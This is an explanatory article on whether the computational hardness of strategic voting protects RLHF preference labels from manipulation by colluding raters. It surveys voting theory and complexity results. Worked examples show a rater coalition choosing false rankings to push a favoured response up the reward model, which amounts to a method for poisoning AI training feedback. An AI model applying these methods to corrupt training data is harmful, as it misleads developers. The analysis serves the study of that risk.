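# Does the computational hardness of strategic voting protect human feedback for AI training from manipulation by raters?

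## What is being asked, and what does one need to know first?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments. People called raters compare responses the model has written, and training pushes the model towards the kind of response they preferred. A rater's report of which of two responses is better is called a preference label. Developers want honest labels, but a rater can misreport their preference to get a result they like better. Voting theorists call this manipulation when a voter does it, and they have studied it for more than fifty years. One of their ideas is that manipulation may be possible in principle but too hard to compute in practice. The question is whether this computational hardness offers any protection to the human feedback used to train AI.

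Suppose a developer has four candidate responses to the prompt "What should I take for a headache?" and wants to know which one people like best. Two hundred raters log in one after another. Each compares all six pairs of responses and can see how many comparisons each response has won so far. Response A recommends a particular brand of painkiller, and twenty of the raters have ties to its maker and have agreed to try to get A into first place. The sixty-first rater is one of them. She can see the totals from the first sixty raters and knows which of the other nineteen are still to come, but she doesn't know what the remaining raters outside the group will report.

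If she wants A to finish first whatever the outsiders do, she should prefer A in the three comparisons that involve it. Her best answers in the other three, between B, C and D, depend on which rival threatens A, which in turn depends on labels that don't exist yet. *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2013) proved that this kind of problem is extremely hard to solve under some voting rules. Its theorems are about elections, though, and applying them to preference labels takes a further argument.

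### How labels train a model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF in three steps. First, the developer has raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses instead, and a ranking of four amounts to six preference labels. Next, the developer fits a reward model, a program that assigns a number to any response, so that its numbers match the labels as closely as possible. Developers usually build one by converting a language model to output a single score (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Finally, the developer trains the AI model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference version of the model (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*,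 2026).

Raters influence the finished model indirectly rather than by voting on it. Their labels train the reward model, which then scores many responses that no rater saw.

Developers can collect all the labels before training or collect more during it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first approach offline and the second online. Voting theory uses "online" differently. There, online manipulation means manipulation by a coalition whose current voter knows the votes already cast but not those that outsiders will cast later.

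The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then the chance that A wins is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. To fit the model, the developer works backwards from the observed labels to find the scores that make them most probable. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If ten of those 73 had reported B instead, the gap would fall by nearly half, to ln(63/37), or about 0.53. A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, so the arithmetic is never this simple, but labels move scores in the same direction.

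When raters disagree, fitting a single reward model to all their feedback combines their preferences, in a way that Conitzer and colleagues consider rather opaque and flawed. Combining preferences this way is in effect a vote, so voting theory is relevant to it.

### Voting rules, and a voter who gains by lying

A voting rule takes everyone's ballots, typically rankings of the options, and returns a winner. Many familiar rules are scoring rules, which Hemaspaandra and colleagues define by a scoring vector. This is a list of whole numbers (α₁, α₂, …, αₘ) that never increases from left to right, with one number for each of the m places on a ballot. An option earns α₁ points from each ballot that ranks it first, α₂ from each that ranks it second, and so on. The option with the most points wins.

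Suppose three raters rank the four headache responses. Two rank B first, then A, C and D. The third, who belongs to the painkiller group, sincerely ranks A first, then B, C and D.

| Rule | Scoring vector for four options | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-approval | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Borda count | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

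Plurality looks only at first places. Under k-approval the top k places on each ballot earn a point, so plurality is 1-approval. Veto is the reverse of plurality, with a point for every option except the one in last place. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on the ballot, which is the same as the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins there. So the running total on the raters' screen, if every rater's six labels fit together into a ranking, is a Borda count. (Some standard approaches to RLHF use Borda implicitly, as Conitzer and colleagues mention in passing.)

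The choice of voting rule can change which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots over three options. The Borda count puts C first, ranked pairs (a rule that works from the sizes of head-to-head majorities) puts B first, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first.

Under Borda, B beats A by 8 points to 7 among the three raters, but the third rater's favourite is A. Suppose she knows what the other two have reported and submits A, C, D, B instead of her true ranking. A still has 7 points, while B drops to 6, C rises to 4 and D rises to 1, so A wins. These ballots come from *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij, 2026), which also quotes Borda's reply to critics of his rule, "My rule is intended for honest men!" The third rater's false ballot implies six pairwise preference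 labels, four of which are true. The two false labels place C and D above B, and every label involving A is true.

Raters can use the same sort of trick. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters score a response out of 10, and the developer takes the average. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, which would make the average 5. She gives it a 0 instead, which lowers the average to 4, closer to her real opinion.

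### Why no sensible rule is safe

A rule is strategyproof if no single voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof because a voter who switches to the option she likes less can only help it win. A rater who cares only about which of two responses wins their one comparison therefore has no reason to lie. With a third response, a rater can have a reason to lie, because labels comparing B and C can affect whether A or B comes out ahead.

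Could some cleverer rule avoid this? Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the answer is no, under conditions that Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state as follows. Take a rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more options and accepts any ranking as a ballot. Then at least one of these is true:

- the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins;
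- it is imposing, meaning that some option can't win however people vote;
- it is manipulable.

Hardly anyone would accept a rule of either of the first two kinds, which leaves manipulation.

A special case, close to one that Procaccia and colleagues work through, shows how the dictator arises. Suppose four voters rank five options, and the rule is strategyproof and treats all options alike. It follows that if A wins, it still wins after any change to the ballots in which no voter moves a rival from below A to above it. It also follows that an option can't win if every voter ranks the same other option above it. Suppose the ballots are ABCDE, BCDAE, CDABE and DABCE. E can't win, and the other four options are in symmetrical positions, so we can assume that A wins. Now suppose the first ballot changes to ADBCE and the other three become DABCE. No voter has moved a rival from below A to above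 it, so A still wins, even though three of the four voters prefer D.

Now voter 2 moves A to the bottom of her ballot. Everyone ranks D above B, C and E, so the winner is either A or D. If D won, voter 2 would have gained from a false ballot, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof. So A still wins. Voters 3 and 4 then do the same in turn, and A still wins, although everyone except voter 1 now ranks it last. The others cannot rank A any lower, so A wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first. Because the rule treats all options alike, the same is true of any other option that voter 1 ranks first.

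Relaxing these conditions makes some strategyproof rules possible. If the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite, then choosing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof. The same holds for the rating example, where the median would have stayed at 6 whatever the third rater did. But a developer can't make people's preferences fit this pattern. Conitzer and Walsh are no more hopeful about adding randomness. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof rule with a random element has to be a lottery over rules that each either depend on at most one voter's ballot or allow at most two options to win.

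### The 1989 proposal

The theorem implies that a profitable lie exists in some elections, but not that anyone can find it. Since manipulation can't be ruled out, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed choosing a voting rule under which the winner is quick to compute but a successful manipulation is not. They wrote that voting methods should be "easy to use but hard to abuse", and compared this aim to that of cryptography, where the holder of a key can read a message easily but an eavesdropper can't.

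Trying every ballot to find a useful lie soon becomes impractical, because four options allow 24 rankings and twenty allow about 2.4 billion billion. Under many rules, a voter who knows all the other ballots can instead use a greedy method from Bartholdi and colleagues. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without stopping the favourite from winning, and gives up if there isn't one. In the three-rater election, B can't go second, because it would finish with 8 points to A's 7, but C can. B can't go third either, because it would tie with A at 7, so D goes third and B goes last. This is the same false ballot as before. The method always finds a winning ballot, if there is one, under plurality, Borda and a large family of other rules in which each option has a score that can't fall when it moves up a ballot. Those rules therefore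 offer no computational protection against a single voter who knows all the other ballots.

Second-order Copeland, which chess federations have used to break ties, is the rule that does resist manipulation. An option's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head contests it wins minus the number it loses. Its second-order score is the sum of the Copeland scores of the options it has beaten. The greedy method fails here because moving an option up the ballot also changes how much its defeated opponents add to other options' second-order scores, so the manipulator can't settle one place at a time.

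The proof that no other fast method will work, on standard assumptions, uses a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the solver must choose a value for every variable so that each clause has at least one alternative that holds. Bartholdi and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into an election. Each variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", in an exact tie that the manipulator's ballot will break. Each clause has a candidate who has already beaten the three candidates that stand for its alternatives, and who catches up with the manipulator's favourite only if all three win their ties. If a candidate's loss is taken to mean that its alternative holds, the favourite wins outright exactly when every clause is satisfied. A fast way to manipulate every such election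 would therefore also give a fast way to solve every such puzzle, which nobody has found. Conitzer and Walsh report similar proofs for several other rules, including instant runoff.

Schierreich (2024), in *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era*, calls this kind of protection the "complexity shield", though it rules out less than the name suggests. Schierreich explains that such a hardness result is evidence against a method that is fast, always finds the best answer and works on every instance, and that would-be manipulators can try giving up any one of these three properties. This is worst-case hardness, and Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown nothing stronger. Some elections are hard to manipulate under their rule, but they couldn't say how many.

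### "There exists" and "for all"

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how hard they are to solve. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If the power is 2, an input of size 60 takes about 3,600 steps, while a method whose steps double with each extra unit of input would need more than a billion billion.

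NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of a Sudoku, which may take ages to solve but only seconds to check. Problems in NP have the form "there exists", such as whether there exists a way to fill in the grid, or a ballot for the last voter that makes A win. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

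The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for questions of the form "for all". Suppose the last member of the painkiller group has voted and only outsiders remain. Does A win for all the reports they might make? One set of reports under which A loses is enough to prove that the answer is "no", but there may be no short proof of a "yes".

Harder problems combine the two forms, as in a two-player game such as chess. White can force a win in two moves if there exists a first move such that, for all of Black's replies, there exists a second move that wins. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "there exists" and "for all". A problem on any given level has a fixed number of alternations, however large the input. If the game gets longer as the input grows, the problem can fall outside the hierarchy and into PSPACE, the class of problems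 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such a game may have too many lines of play to explore in a reasonable time, but the memory needed stays polynomial because a computer can explore them one by one and reuse the same memory for each.

The painkiller group is in a game like this. Hemaspaandra and colleagues observe that their model of sequential voting is a contest between two players, the coalition and all the remaining outsiders. The coalition can be sure of its result if there exists a ballot for the current member such that, for all ballots from the outsiders who vote next, there exists a ballot for the next member, and so on until the queue ends with the result the coalition wants. The outsiders count as an opponent because the coalition wants a guarantee, even though real outsiders aren't conspiring against anybody.

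P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside the polynomial hierarchy, and the hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. Every hardness claim in this area assumes that the relevant classes are different. If P and NP were equal, the hierarchy would collapse into P, and computational hardness would no longer protect against manipulation, at least in theory. As of late November 2026, whether they are equal was still an open question. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, and that even a proof that they are equal might not supply a method fast enough to use.

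The question of whether P differs from NP has looked less remote since 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. Those two classes concern the size of algebraic circuits, which are computations built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes VP versus VNP as a central algebraic analogue of P versus NP that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for it. A proof that P and NP differ would make the conditional hardness results unconditional, because no fast method could then solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, or of anything harder. It still wouldn't establish that each class on the ladder is harder than the one below.

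### Three different obstacles

A rater who might manipulate can run into three obstacles, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A rater may lack an incentive to manipulate the result. Under a strategyproof rule no lie would help her, and under any rule she may not care which response wins. She may also lack information. The third rater in the Borda example needed to know that B was one point ahead of A, and without that she might have buried B to no effect or buried the wrong rival. Or she may have the motive and the facts but lack the computing power to work out what to report.

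The hardness results concern only the last of these. Bartholdi and colleagues say their rule is supposed to hold up "even assuming free and perfect information", and they measure the time it takes to process that information. They thought it prudent to assume a well-informed opponent. Conitzer and colleagues are wary of relying on voters' ignorance for much the same reason. Voters who know less about one another may have less reason to misreport, but a designer often can't guarantee that they will stay ignorant, just as a software company can't count on attackers never learning how its product works.

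In sequential voting, the second and third obstacles are connected. The coalition doesn't know the later ballots, so to guarantee a win it must find votes that work for every possible set of them, which makes the computation harder. But the theorems are about how hard it is to tell whether a guaranteed win is available. A coalition that is content with a good chance of winning faces a different problem, and may be able to succeed by guessing.

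The painkiller group has a motive, and the panel on the screen gives it much of the information it needs. The remaining obstacle is computation, and its difficulty depends on who is voting and when. If one member votes last and the highest running total wins, the greedy method gives her the answer at once. If two members vote together at the end, the same problem is already NP-hard under the Borda count, as Conitzer and Walsh report. The sixty-first rater is in neither position, because 139 people, most of them strangers, vote after her.

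## How hard can it be to manipulate an election in which votes come one at a time?

The sixty-first rater is at what Hemaspaandra and colleagues call the "magnifying-glass moment", when a coalition member has to choose her ballot. They first circulated their model of it in 2012, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues published the journal version in 2014. In the model, she knows every ballot so far, not just the totals, as well as the order in which the remaining voters will vote and which of them are her allies. Her coalition shares one ranking of the candidates, and it names a candidate d as the worst result it will accept. The problem is then a yes-or-no question:

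Can she cast a ballot now that, however the outsiders vote later, lets her and her allies ensure that the winners include d or someone they like better?

Her allies will see every ballot cast before their own, so they can adapt to what the outsiders do. Which acceptable candidate wins may also differ from case to case. A tie for first place counts as a win, which makes a large difference under some voting rules. In a "destructive" version of the problem, the coalition only wants to keep d, and every candidate it likes less than d, from winning.

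The problem that Bartholdi and colleagues studied in 1989 is a special case of the sequential problem, in which the manipulator votes last and will accept only her favourite. If several voters remain and all belong to the coalition, the sequential problem becomes the ordinary one of whether a coalition that knows all the other ballots can win. The sequential problem is therefore at least as hard as the ordinary one under any rule whose winner is easy to compute. For example, the ordinary problem is hard for two members voting together at the end of a Borda election, so the sequential problem is hard under Borda too.

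### Why the coalition wants a guarantee

Suppose the painkiller group ranks the headache responses A, B, C, D. The sixty-first rater has a ballot that guarantees A or B will win whatever happens later, but no ballot that guarantees A. Hemaspaandra and colleagues would call the ballot that guarantees A or B a best one. This is "maxi-min" reasoning, in which a player picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. To find out how much it can guarantee, the coalition can repeat the yes-or-no question with different choices of d. If it can guarantee C or better, it tries B. With twenty candidates, five well-chosen questions are enough, because each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities.

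The idea comes from the study of online algorithms, programs that must act on the data they have before the rest arrives. Researchers often grade such a program by its competitive ratio, which compares its result with the best result possible with perfect foresight. If a program never spends more than twice what someone with perfect foresight would have spent, its ratio is 2. Hemaspaandra and colleagues don't use a ratio for voting because a ranking shows which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much. They think it would be "a severely improper step" to invent the missing numbers, for example by assuming that every voter likes her third-from-last candidate exactly three times as much as her last.

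Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe are less strict in a companion paper, *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (2012), about an election organiser who adds or removes voters as the vote goes on. They accept that some rules, such as scoring rules, can be read as giving numerical information, and they leave a study based on ratios as an open problem. They also call the organiser in their model "very pessimistic", which also describes the coalition here. The painkiller group might not be so pessimistic. It could measure its gains in sales, and it might prefer a nine-in-ten chance of putting A first to a guarantee of B. Their model of the coalition can't represent that preference, because it gives the coalition an all-or-nothing goal.

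### A coalition of two

For example, ten raters rank the four responses in a Borda election. The eighth and tenth belong to the painkiller group, which will accept only A, and the ninth is an outsider. After seven raters, A is last with 9 points, behind B with 12, C with 11 and D with 10. The group can still guarantee that A at least ties for first. The table shows the running totals when the outsider's ranking hurts A's chances as much as possible.

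| Rater | Ballot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | | 9 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Eighth (coalition) | A, D, C, B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ninth (outsider) | B, C, D, A | 12 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Tenth (coalition) | A, D, C, B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The eighth rater has 24 possible ballots and only this one works. If the outsider puts A last, A can finish with no more than 15 points. The outsider can also add 3 points to any rival, so each rival must have 12 or fewer when the outsider votes. The eighth rater can ensure this only by putting A first and ranking the other three so that their totals are equal. Her ballot therefore reverses her true order of B, C and D.

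The tenth rater puts A first and ranks the rivals in the opposite order to the outsider, so she has to vote after the outsider. If the group had to settle both its ballots in advance, it could not guarantee that A wins. B, C and D have 33 points between them after seven raters, and two ballots with A on top would bring their total to 39. At least one rival would then have 13 or more, and the outsider could lift it to at least 16 by putting it first. If the outsider also put A last, A would finish on 15. Putting A lower on either of the group's ballots would reduce A's score and add to the rivals' total.

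In symbols, with ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all", the group's question about this election is

∃b₁ ∀o₁ ∃b₂ : A is among the winners.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the coalition's ballots and o₁ is the outsider's. If more outsiders vote after the tenth rater, the question gains another "for all". The general form for a coalition of two is

∃b₁ ∀o₁ ∃b₂ ∀o₂ : the winners include d or a candidate the coalition likes better.

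Now o₁ stands for all the outsiders' ballots between the two members' votes, and o₂ for all those after the second member's vote. A hundred outsiders voting in a row add only one "for all", because the coalition can't react until one of its own members votes. The number of alternations therefore depends on how many coalition members have yet to vote, and outsiders can add to it only by voting between or after those members.

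### How high the difficulty can go

A question with four alternating blocks that begins with "there exists" belongs to level 4 of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further coalition member adds two blocks. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that if the winners are easy to compute and at most k coalition members have yet to vote (counting the current one), the problem is no harder than level 2k. They also proved that this limit is tight in general, since for every k there is a rule with easily computed winners under which the problem is complete for level 2k, meaning that it is in that level and as hard as anything in it. If a coalition member always votes last, there is no final "for all" block and the level is 2k − 1.

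If all nineteen of the sixty-first rater's allies are still to come, k is 20 and the general limit is level 40. If the coalition can be any size, no fixed level is enough. The problem is in PSPACE for every rule whose votes are easy to count, and for some of these rules it is PSPACE-complete. Voting in sequence can therefore make the problem much harder than in an ordinary election, where the manipulators know all the other ballots and the corresponding limit is only NP, since the question has a single "there exists".

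The limit is PSPACE because, as in any such game, a computer can reuse the same memory for each line of play. If the sixty-first rater and the 139 after her each rank four responses, their ballots can be filled in 24¹⁴⁰ ways, a number with 194 digits, but the computer only has to store 140 ballots at a time and its place in the search.

This argument still works if counting the votes is hard, as long as the count needs only a polynomial amount of memory. One real example is Stable Voting, which a website uses for daily public polls. It picks its winner by working out who would win if one candidate dropped out, then who would win if another did, and so on. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) proves that finding the winner is PSPACE-complete and reports that in practice the computation limits elections to around 25 to 30 candidates.

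It follows that manipulating Stable Voting in sequence is PSPACE-hard when votes can have different weights. If the last voter is a manipulator whose vote has weight zero, which the model allows, then deciding whether she can make A win is the same as deciding whether A has already won. But this hardness doesn't help anyone running an election, because they would have as much trouble computing the winner as the manipulators would. The interesting theorem is therefore the one about rules whose winners are easy to compute.

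### A candidate whose name is a formula

To prove that theorem, Hemaspaandra and colleagues start from a problem that everyone already knows to be PSPACE-complete. It is to decide whether a logical formula is true when "there exists" or "for all" governs each of its variables. An example is

∃x ∀y ∃z : (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

This formula is true because whoever chooses x and z can make x true, wait to see y, and then give z the opposite value from y. The order matters because if z had to be chosen before y, an opponent could always pick a value of y that made one of the brackets false.

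Hemaspaandra and colleagues designed a voting rule under which an election is a game of exactly this kind. A candidate's name is only a string of symbols, so it can spell out a formula. For the example above, let one candidate have the part after the colon as its name, and let the other two be P and Q. There are three voters. Voters 1 and 3 belong to the coalition and voter 2 is an outsider. The official who counts the votes follows these steps:

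1. Find the candidate whose name comes first in alphabetical order and read the name as a formula. If it isn't a formula of the right form, or if there are too few voters or candidates to give every variable a value, nobody wins.
2. Put the voters in alphabetical order. The first voter's ballot will set the first group of variables, the second voter's ballot the second group, and so on. In the example each group has one variable.
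3. Cross the formula off each ballot and take the remaining candidates in pairs, starting from the bottom. If the two names in a pair appear in alphabetical order, with P above Q, the corresponding variable is true. If Q is above P, it is false.
4. Put these values into the formula. If it comes out true, every candidate wins. If it comes out false, nobody does.

Counting the votes is easy, because checking a formula is quick once every variable has a value. A voter can express any combination of values, provided there are two spare candidates for each variable in the largest group. A group of ten variables needs 21 candidates, because the formula is also a candidate.

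Voter 1 ranks P above Q, which makes x true. Voter 2, the outsider, can make y true or false. Voter 3 looks at voter 2's ballot and ranks P and Q in the opposite order, so z differs from y. The formula is then true and every candidate wins, including the coalition's favourite. If the original statement had been false, then whatever the coalition did, the outsider could have cast a ballot that left the election without a winner. So the coalition can guarantee success exactly when the statement is true.

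The same translation works for a statement of any length. Each "there exists" becomes a coalition member and each "for all" becomes an outsider. The official sorts voters by name rather than by when they voted, so the translation gives them names whose alphabetical order matches the order of voting. Anyone with a fast method for manipulating every election under this rule could quickly decide every such statement, and therefore every problem in PSPACE. For the level-2k theorem, Hemaspaandra and colleagues use the same construction with at most k manipulators and 2k groups of variables.

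### What the artificial rule can tell us about real ones

No one would use this rule to choose anything, because either every candidate wins or none does, and renaming a candidate or a voter can change the result. Hemaspaandra and colleagues built it only to prove that sequential manipulation can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE even when the votes are easy to count. For the Borda count, or any other rule a developer might use, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the difficulty. The true difficulty could be anywhere below that, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues found that some well-known rules are easy to manipulate in sequence.

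Unlike the artificial rule, the Borda count depends only on the totals, not on which voter cast which ballot. Many different histories lead to the same totals, so instead of examining all 24¹⁴⁰ continuations, a computer can work backwards from the end of the queue, recording for each possible set of totals whether the coalition can still force a win. With 200 raters and four responses, no response can have more than 600 points and any three totals determine the fourth, so there are fewer than 220 million sets to consider at each stage. An ordinary computer could do this, so the headache example, as it stands, is not a hard instance. The shortcut becomes useless as the number of responses grows, because the number of possible sets of totals grows exponentially with it.

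Strategic voting can be PSPACE-complete under more familiar rules too, in some settings. In *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections*, Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov (2026) consider parties that hold their primaries one after another, each under first-past-the-post, before a general election between the nominees. Voters see who has won the earlier primaries. The problem is to decide whether a voter can guarantee herself a result of at least a given value whatever her opponents do. For a fixed number of primaries, this problem is within the polynomial hierarchy, at a level that rises with that number, but it is PSPACE-complete if the number can grow.

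Their proof resembles the one above. Each variable has a party with two politicians, one for "true" and one for "false", and either the voter or an opponent decides each primary alone. These elections are still contrived, but millions of people use the counting rule. The difficulty comes from the long series of decisions, each of which can depend on the ones before. Long sequences can also make plurality hard when voters know one another's preferences. Elkind (2026) proved this in *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* for a version in which voters may support only their top few candidates or abstain.

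Under a rule for which it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a coalition can guarantee a win, the coalition's practical problem of knowing how to vote is also hard. On standard assumptions, no fast method chooses the right ballot every time. Suppose the coalition had a fast method that never threw away a guaranteed win. Then it could guarantee a win exactly when following the method led to success for all ballots the outsiders might cast. Deciding whether it could guarantee a win would therefore involve a single "for all", which would put the problem in coNP. All of PSPACE would then lie in coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. So a fast method must sometimes throw away a guaranteed win, although it might do so only in elections that never occur in practice.

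### When the coalition doesn't know who votes next

The sixty-first rater knows exactly when her allies will vote, but raters who log in when they have a spare hour may not. Hemaspaandra and colleagues consider a coalition that knows who has yet to vote and which of those voters are its members, but not the order in which they will vote. They ask whether the coalition can guarantee an acceptable winner whatever the order.

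The problem drops to the second level of the hierarchy for every voting rule whose ballots are easy to count, however large the coalition is, even though the coalition now has to deal with every order as well as every set of ballots.

In the ten-rater election, the coalition could guarantee A a share of first place when the outsider voted ninth and the second coalition member voted tenth. If those two swap places, the coalition must cast both its ballots before the outsider votes, and it can no longer guarantee that result. Voting later never hurts a coalition member, because she can still cast the ballot she would have cast earlier, and she may have learned that another would be better. If a single ballot y works against every outsider ballot z, then for every z there is a y that works. The reverse can fail, and it fails in this election because the ballot the tenth rater needs depends on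 how the outsider votes.

So each time a coalition member changes places with an outsider who was due to vote after her, the coalition's position either improves or stays the same. The worst order is the one in which all its members vote first and all the outsiders follow. A coalition that can guarantee success in that order can guarantee it in any other, so this is the only order that needs checking. The question becomes

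∃(all the coalition's ballots) ∀(all the outsiders' ballots) : the winners include d or a candidate the coalition likes better.

No member can count on seeing an outsider's ballot before voting, so there are two blocks instead of up to 2k. This makes the computation easier, but it also makes success harder to guarantee. In the ten-rater election, the group couldn't guarantee success if it didn't know whether its second member would vote before or after the outsider.

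The second level is still above NP, on standard assumptions, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that manipulation can be that hard under some rules with an easy count. They used another artificial rule, in elections where only one manipulator and one outsider have yet to vote. A candidate's name again encodes the problem. The manipulator's ballot encodes a proposed solution, the outsider's encodes an objection, and every candidate wins if the solution withstands the objection. If some solution withstands every possible objection, the manipulator can guarantee a win whichever of them votes first. If there is no such solution, she can't guarantee a win when she votes first, so she can't guarantee one in every order.

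## Which common voting rules remain easy to manipulate in sequence?

Hemaspaandra and colleagues also worked out how hard sequential manipulation is under several common rules. Some are easy to manipulate, and when the others are hard, it has little to do with the long exchange of moves behind the PSPACE theorem. In the table, a voter with weight 8 counts as eight identical voters, and k-veto gives a point to every option except the bottom k on each ballot. A tie for first place counts as a win except in the last row.

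| Rule | Votes | Difficulty for the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Weighted or unweighted | In P |
| k-approval and k-veto, for any fixed k | Unweighted | In P |
| Scoring rules that give every place below first the same points | Weighted | In P |
| All other scoring rules, with a fixed number of candidates | Weighted | NP-hard |
| Veto with three candidates | Weighted | Complete for P with one NP query |
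| Veto with four or more candidates | Weighted | Complete for P with many NP queries |
| Plurality, if only an outright win counts | Weighted | coNP-hard (NP-hard in the destructive version) |

A problem is in "P with NP queries" if a fast program could solve it given instant answers to any questions in NP. Even with a single query, this class contains both NP and coNP. With many queries, it still lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, far below PSPACE.

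### Plurality

Under plurality, a coalition that wants A to win can do no better than vote for A every time, and the outsiders do the most damage if they all vote for A's strongest rival. The test is therefore whether A's total plus the coalition's remaining votes at least equals the rival's total plus the outsiders' remaining votes.

Suppose A has 40 votes, B has 45 and C has 15, and the coalition has 10 votes left. The coalition can bring A to 50 by giving A all 10. If four outsiders have yet to vote, B can reach at most 49, so A will win. If five have yet to vote, B can at most tie at 50, which still counts as a win for the coalition. If six have yet to vote, B can reach 51 and beat A.

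The test is no harder when the coalition would accept several winners. It then compares the acceptable candidate who has the most votes so far with the strongest unacceptable one. If the comparison favours the coalition, its members can all vote for that acceptable candidate, and no unacceptable candidate can finish ahead, even with every outsider's vote. Another acceptable candidate might finish ahead, but the coalition would also accept that result. If the comparison goes against the coalition, the outsiders can all vote for the strongest unacceptable candidate, who will beat every acceptable one however the coalition divides its votes.

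Neither side's plan depends on what the other side does. The coalition therefore gains nothing by watching the later votes come in, and it doesn't need to know the voting order. If votes are weighted, the only change is to add up weights instead of counting voters.

A coalition that fails the test may still have a good chance of success. If every member votes for A and six outsiders have yet to vote, A loses only if all six choose B.

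In the destructive version, the coalition wants to keep B and C from winning, so A has to finish strictly ahead of both. With five outsiders left, the coalition can guarantee A at least a tie for first place, but it can't stop B from sharing that place.

### Veto and approval

Under veto, the option with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose the painkiller group would accept either A or B. So far A has 3 vetoes, B has 4, C has 2 and D has 3, and the group has five votes left. It can use them to raise C and D to 5 vetoes each. To keep both A and B from winning or tying, the outsiders would then have to raise each of them to 6, which takes five votes. If only four outsiders remain, A or B is sure to win or tie for first.

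Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn this into a general test. The coalition can guarantee success if, for some score t, it can hold every unacceptable candidate to t points or fewer and the outsiders can't push every acceptable candidate below t. Each side vetoes only the candidates it wants to stop, so the coalition can again plan all its ballots in advance.

That is no longer true when each voter approves or vetoes two or more candidates. Here is a 2-approval election with four voters. Voters 2 and 4 belong to the coalition and will accept only A as the winner. The last four columns show the running totals.

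| Voter | Approves | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outsider) | B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (coalition) | A, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (outsider) | B, D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 (coalition) | A, C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A can finish with at most 2 points. Voter 2 has to give her second approval to D, because if she gave it to B or C, voter 3 could bring that rival to 3 points. Voter 4 has to approve whichever rival voter 3 left out, because if she had chosen one in advance, voter 3 could have approved it too, and it would have finished with 3 points. This pattern can continue as long as outsiders and coalition members alternate, with each member's ballot depending on the outsider's ballot just before it.

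So the question about this election really does have a long string of "there exists" and "for all", just like the questions in the PSPACE proof. It is easy to answer all the same, because the best reply is always obvious from the totals. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that it is enough to simulate the rest of the election once, with both sides following simple instructions:

- A coalition member approves the acceptable candidates with the most approvals so far. If she has approvals left over, she gives them to the unacceptable candidates with the fewest.
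- An outsider approves the unacceptable candidates with the most approvals so far, and gives any left over to the acceptable candidates with the fewest.

The coalition can guarantee an acceptable winner, however the outsiders vote, if and only if the simulation ends with one. The same method works for k-veto, where each voter approves all but k of the candidates. In the headache example, simulating the last 140 raters would take 140 short steps.

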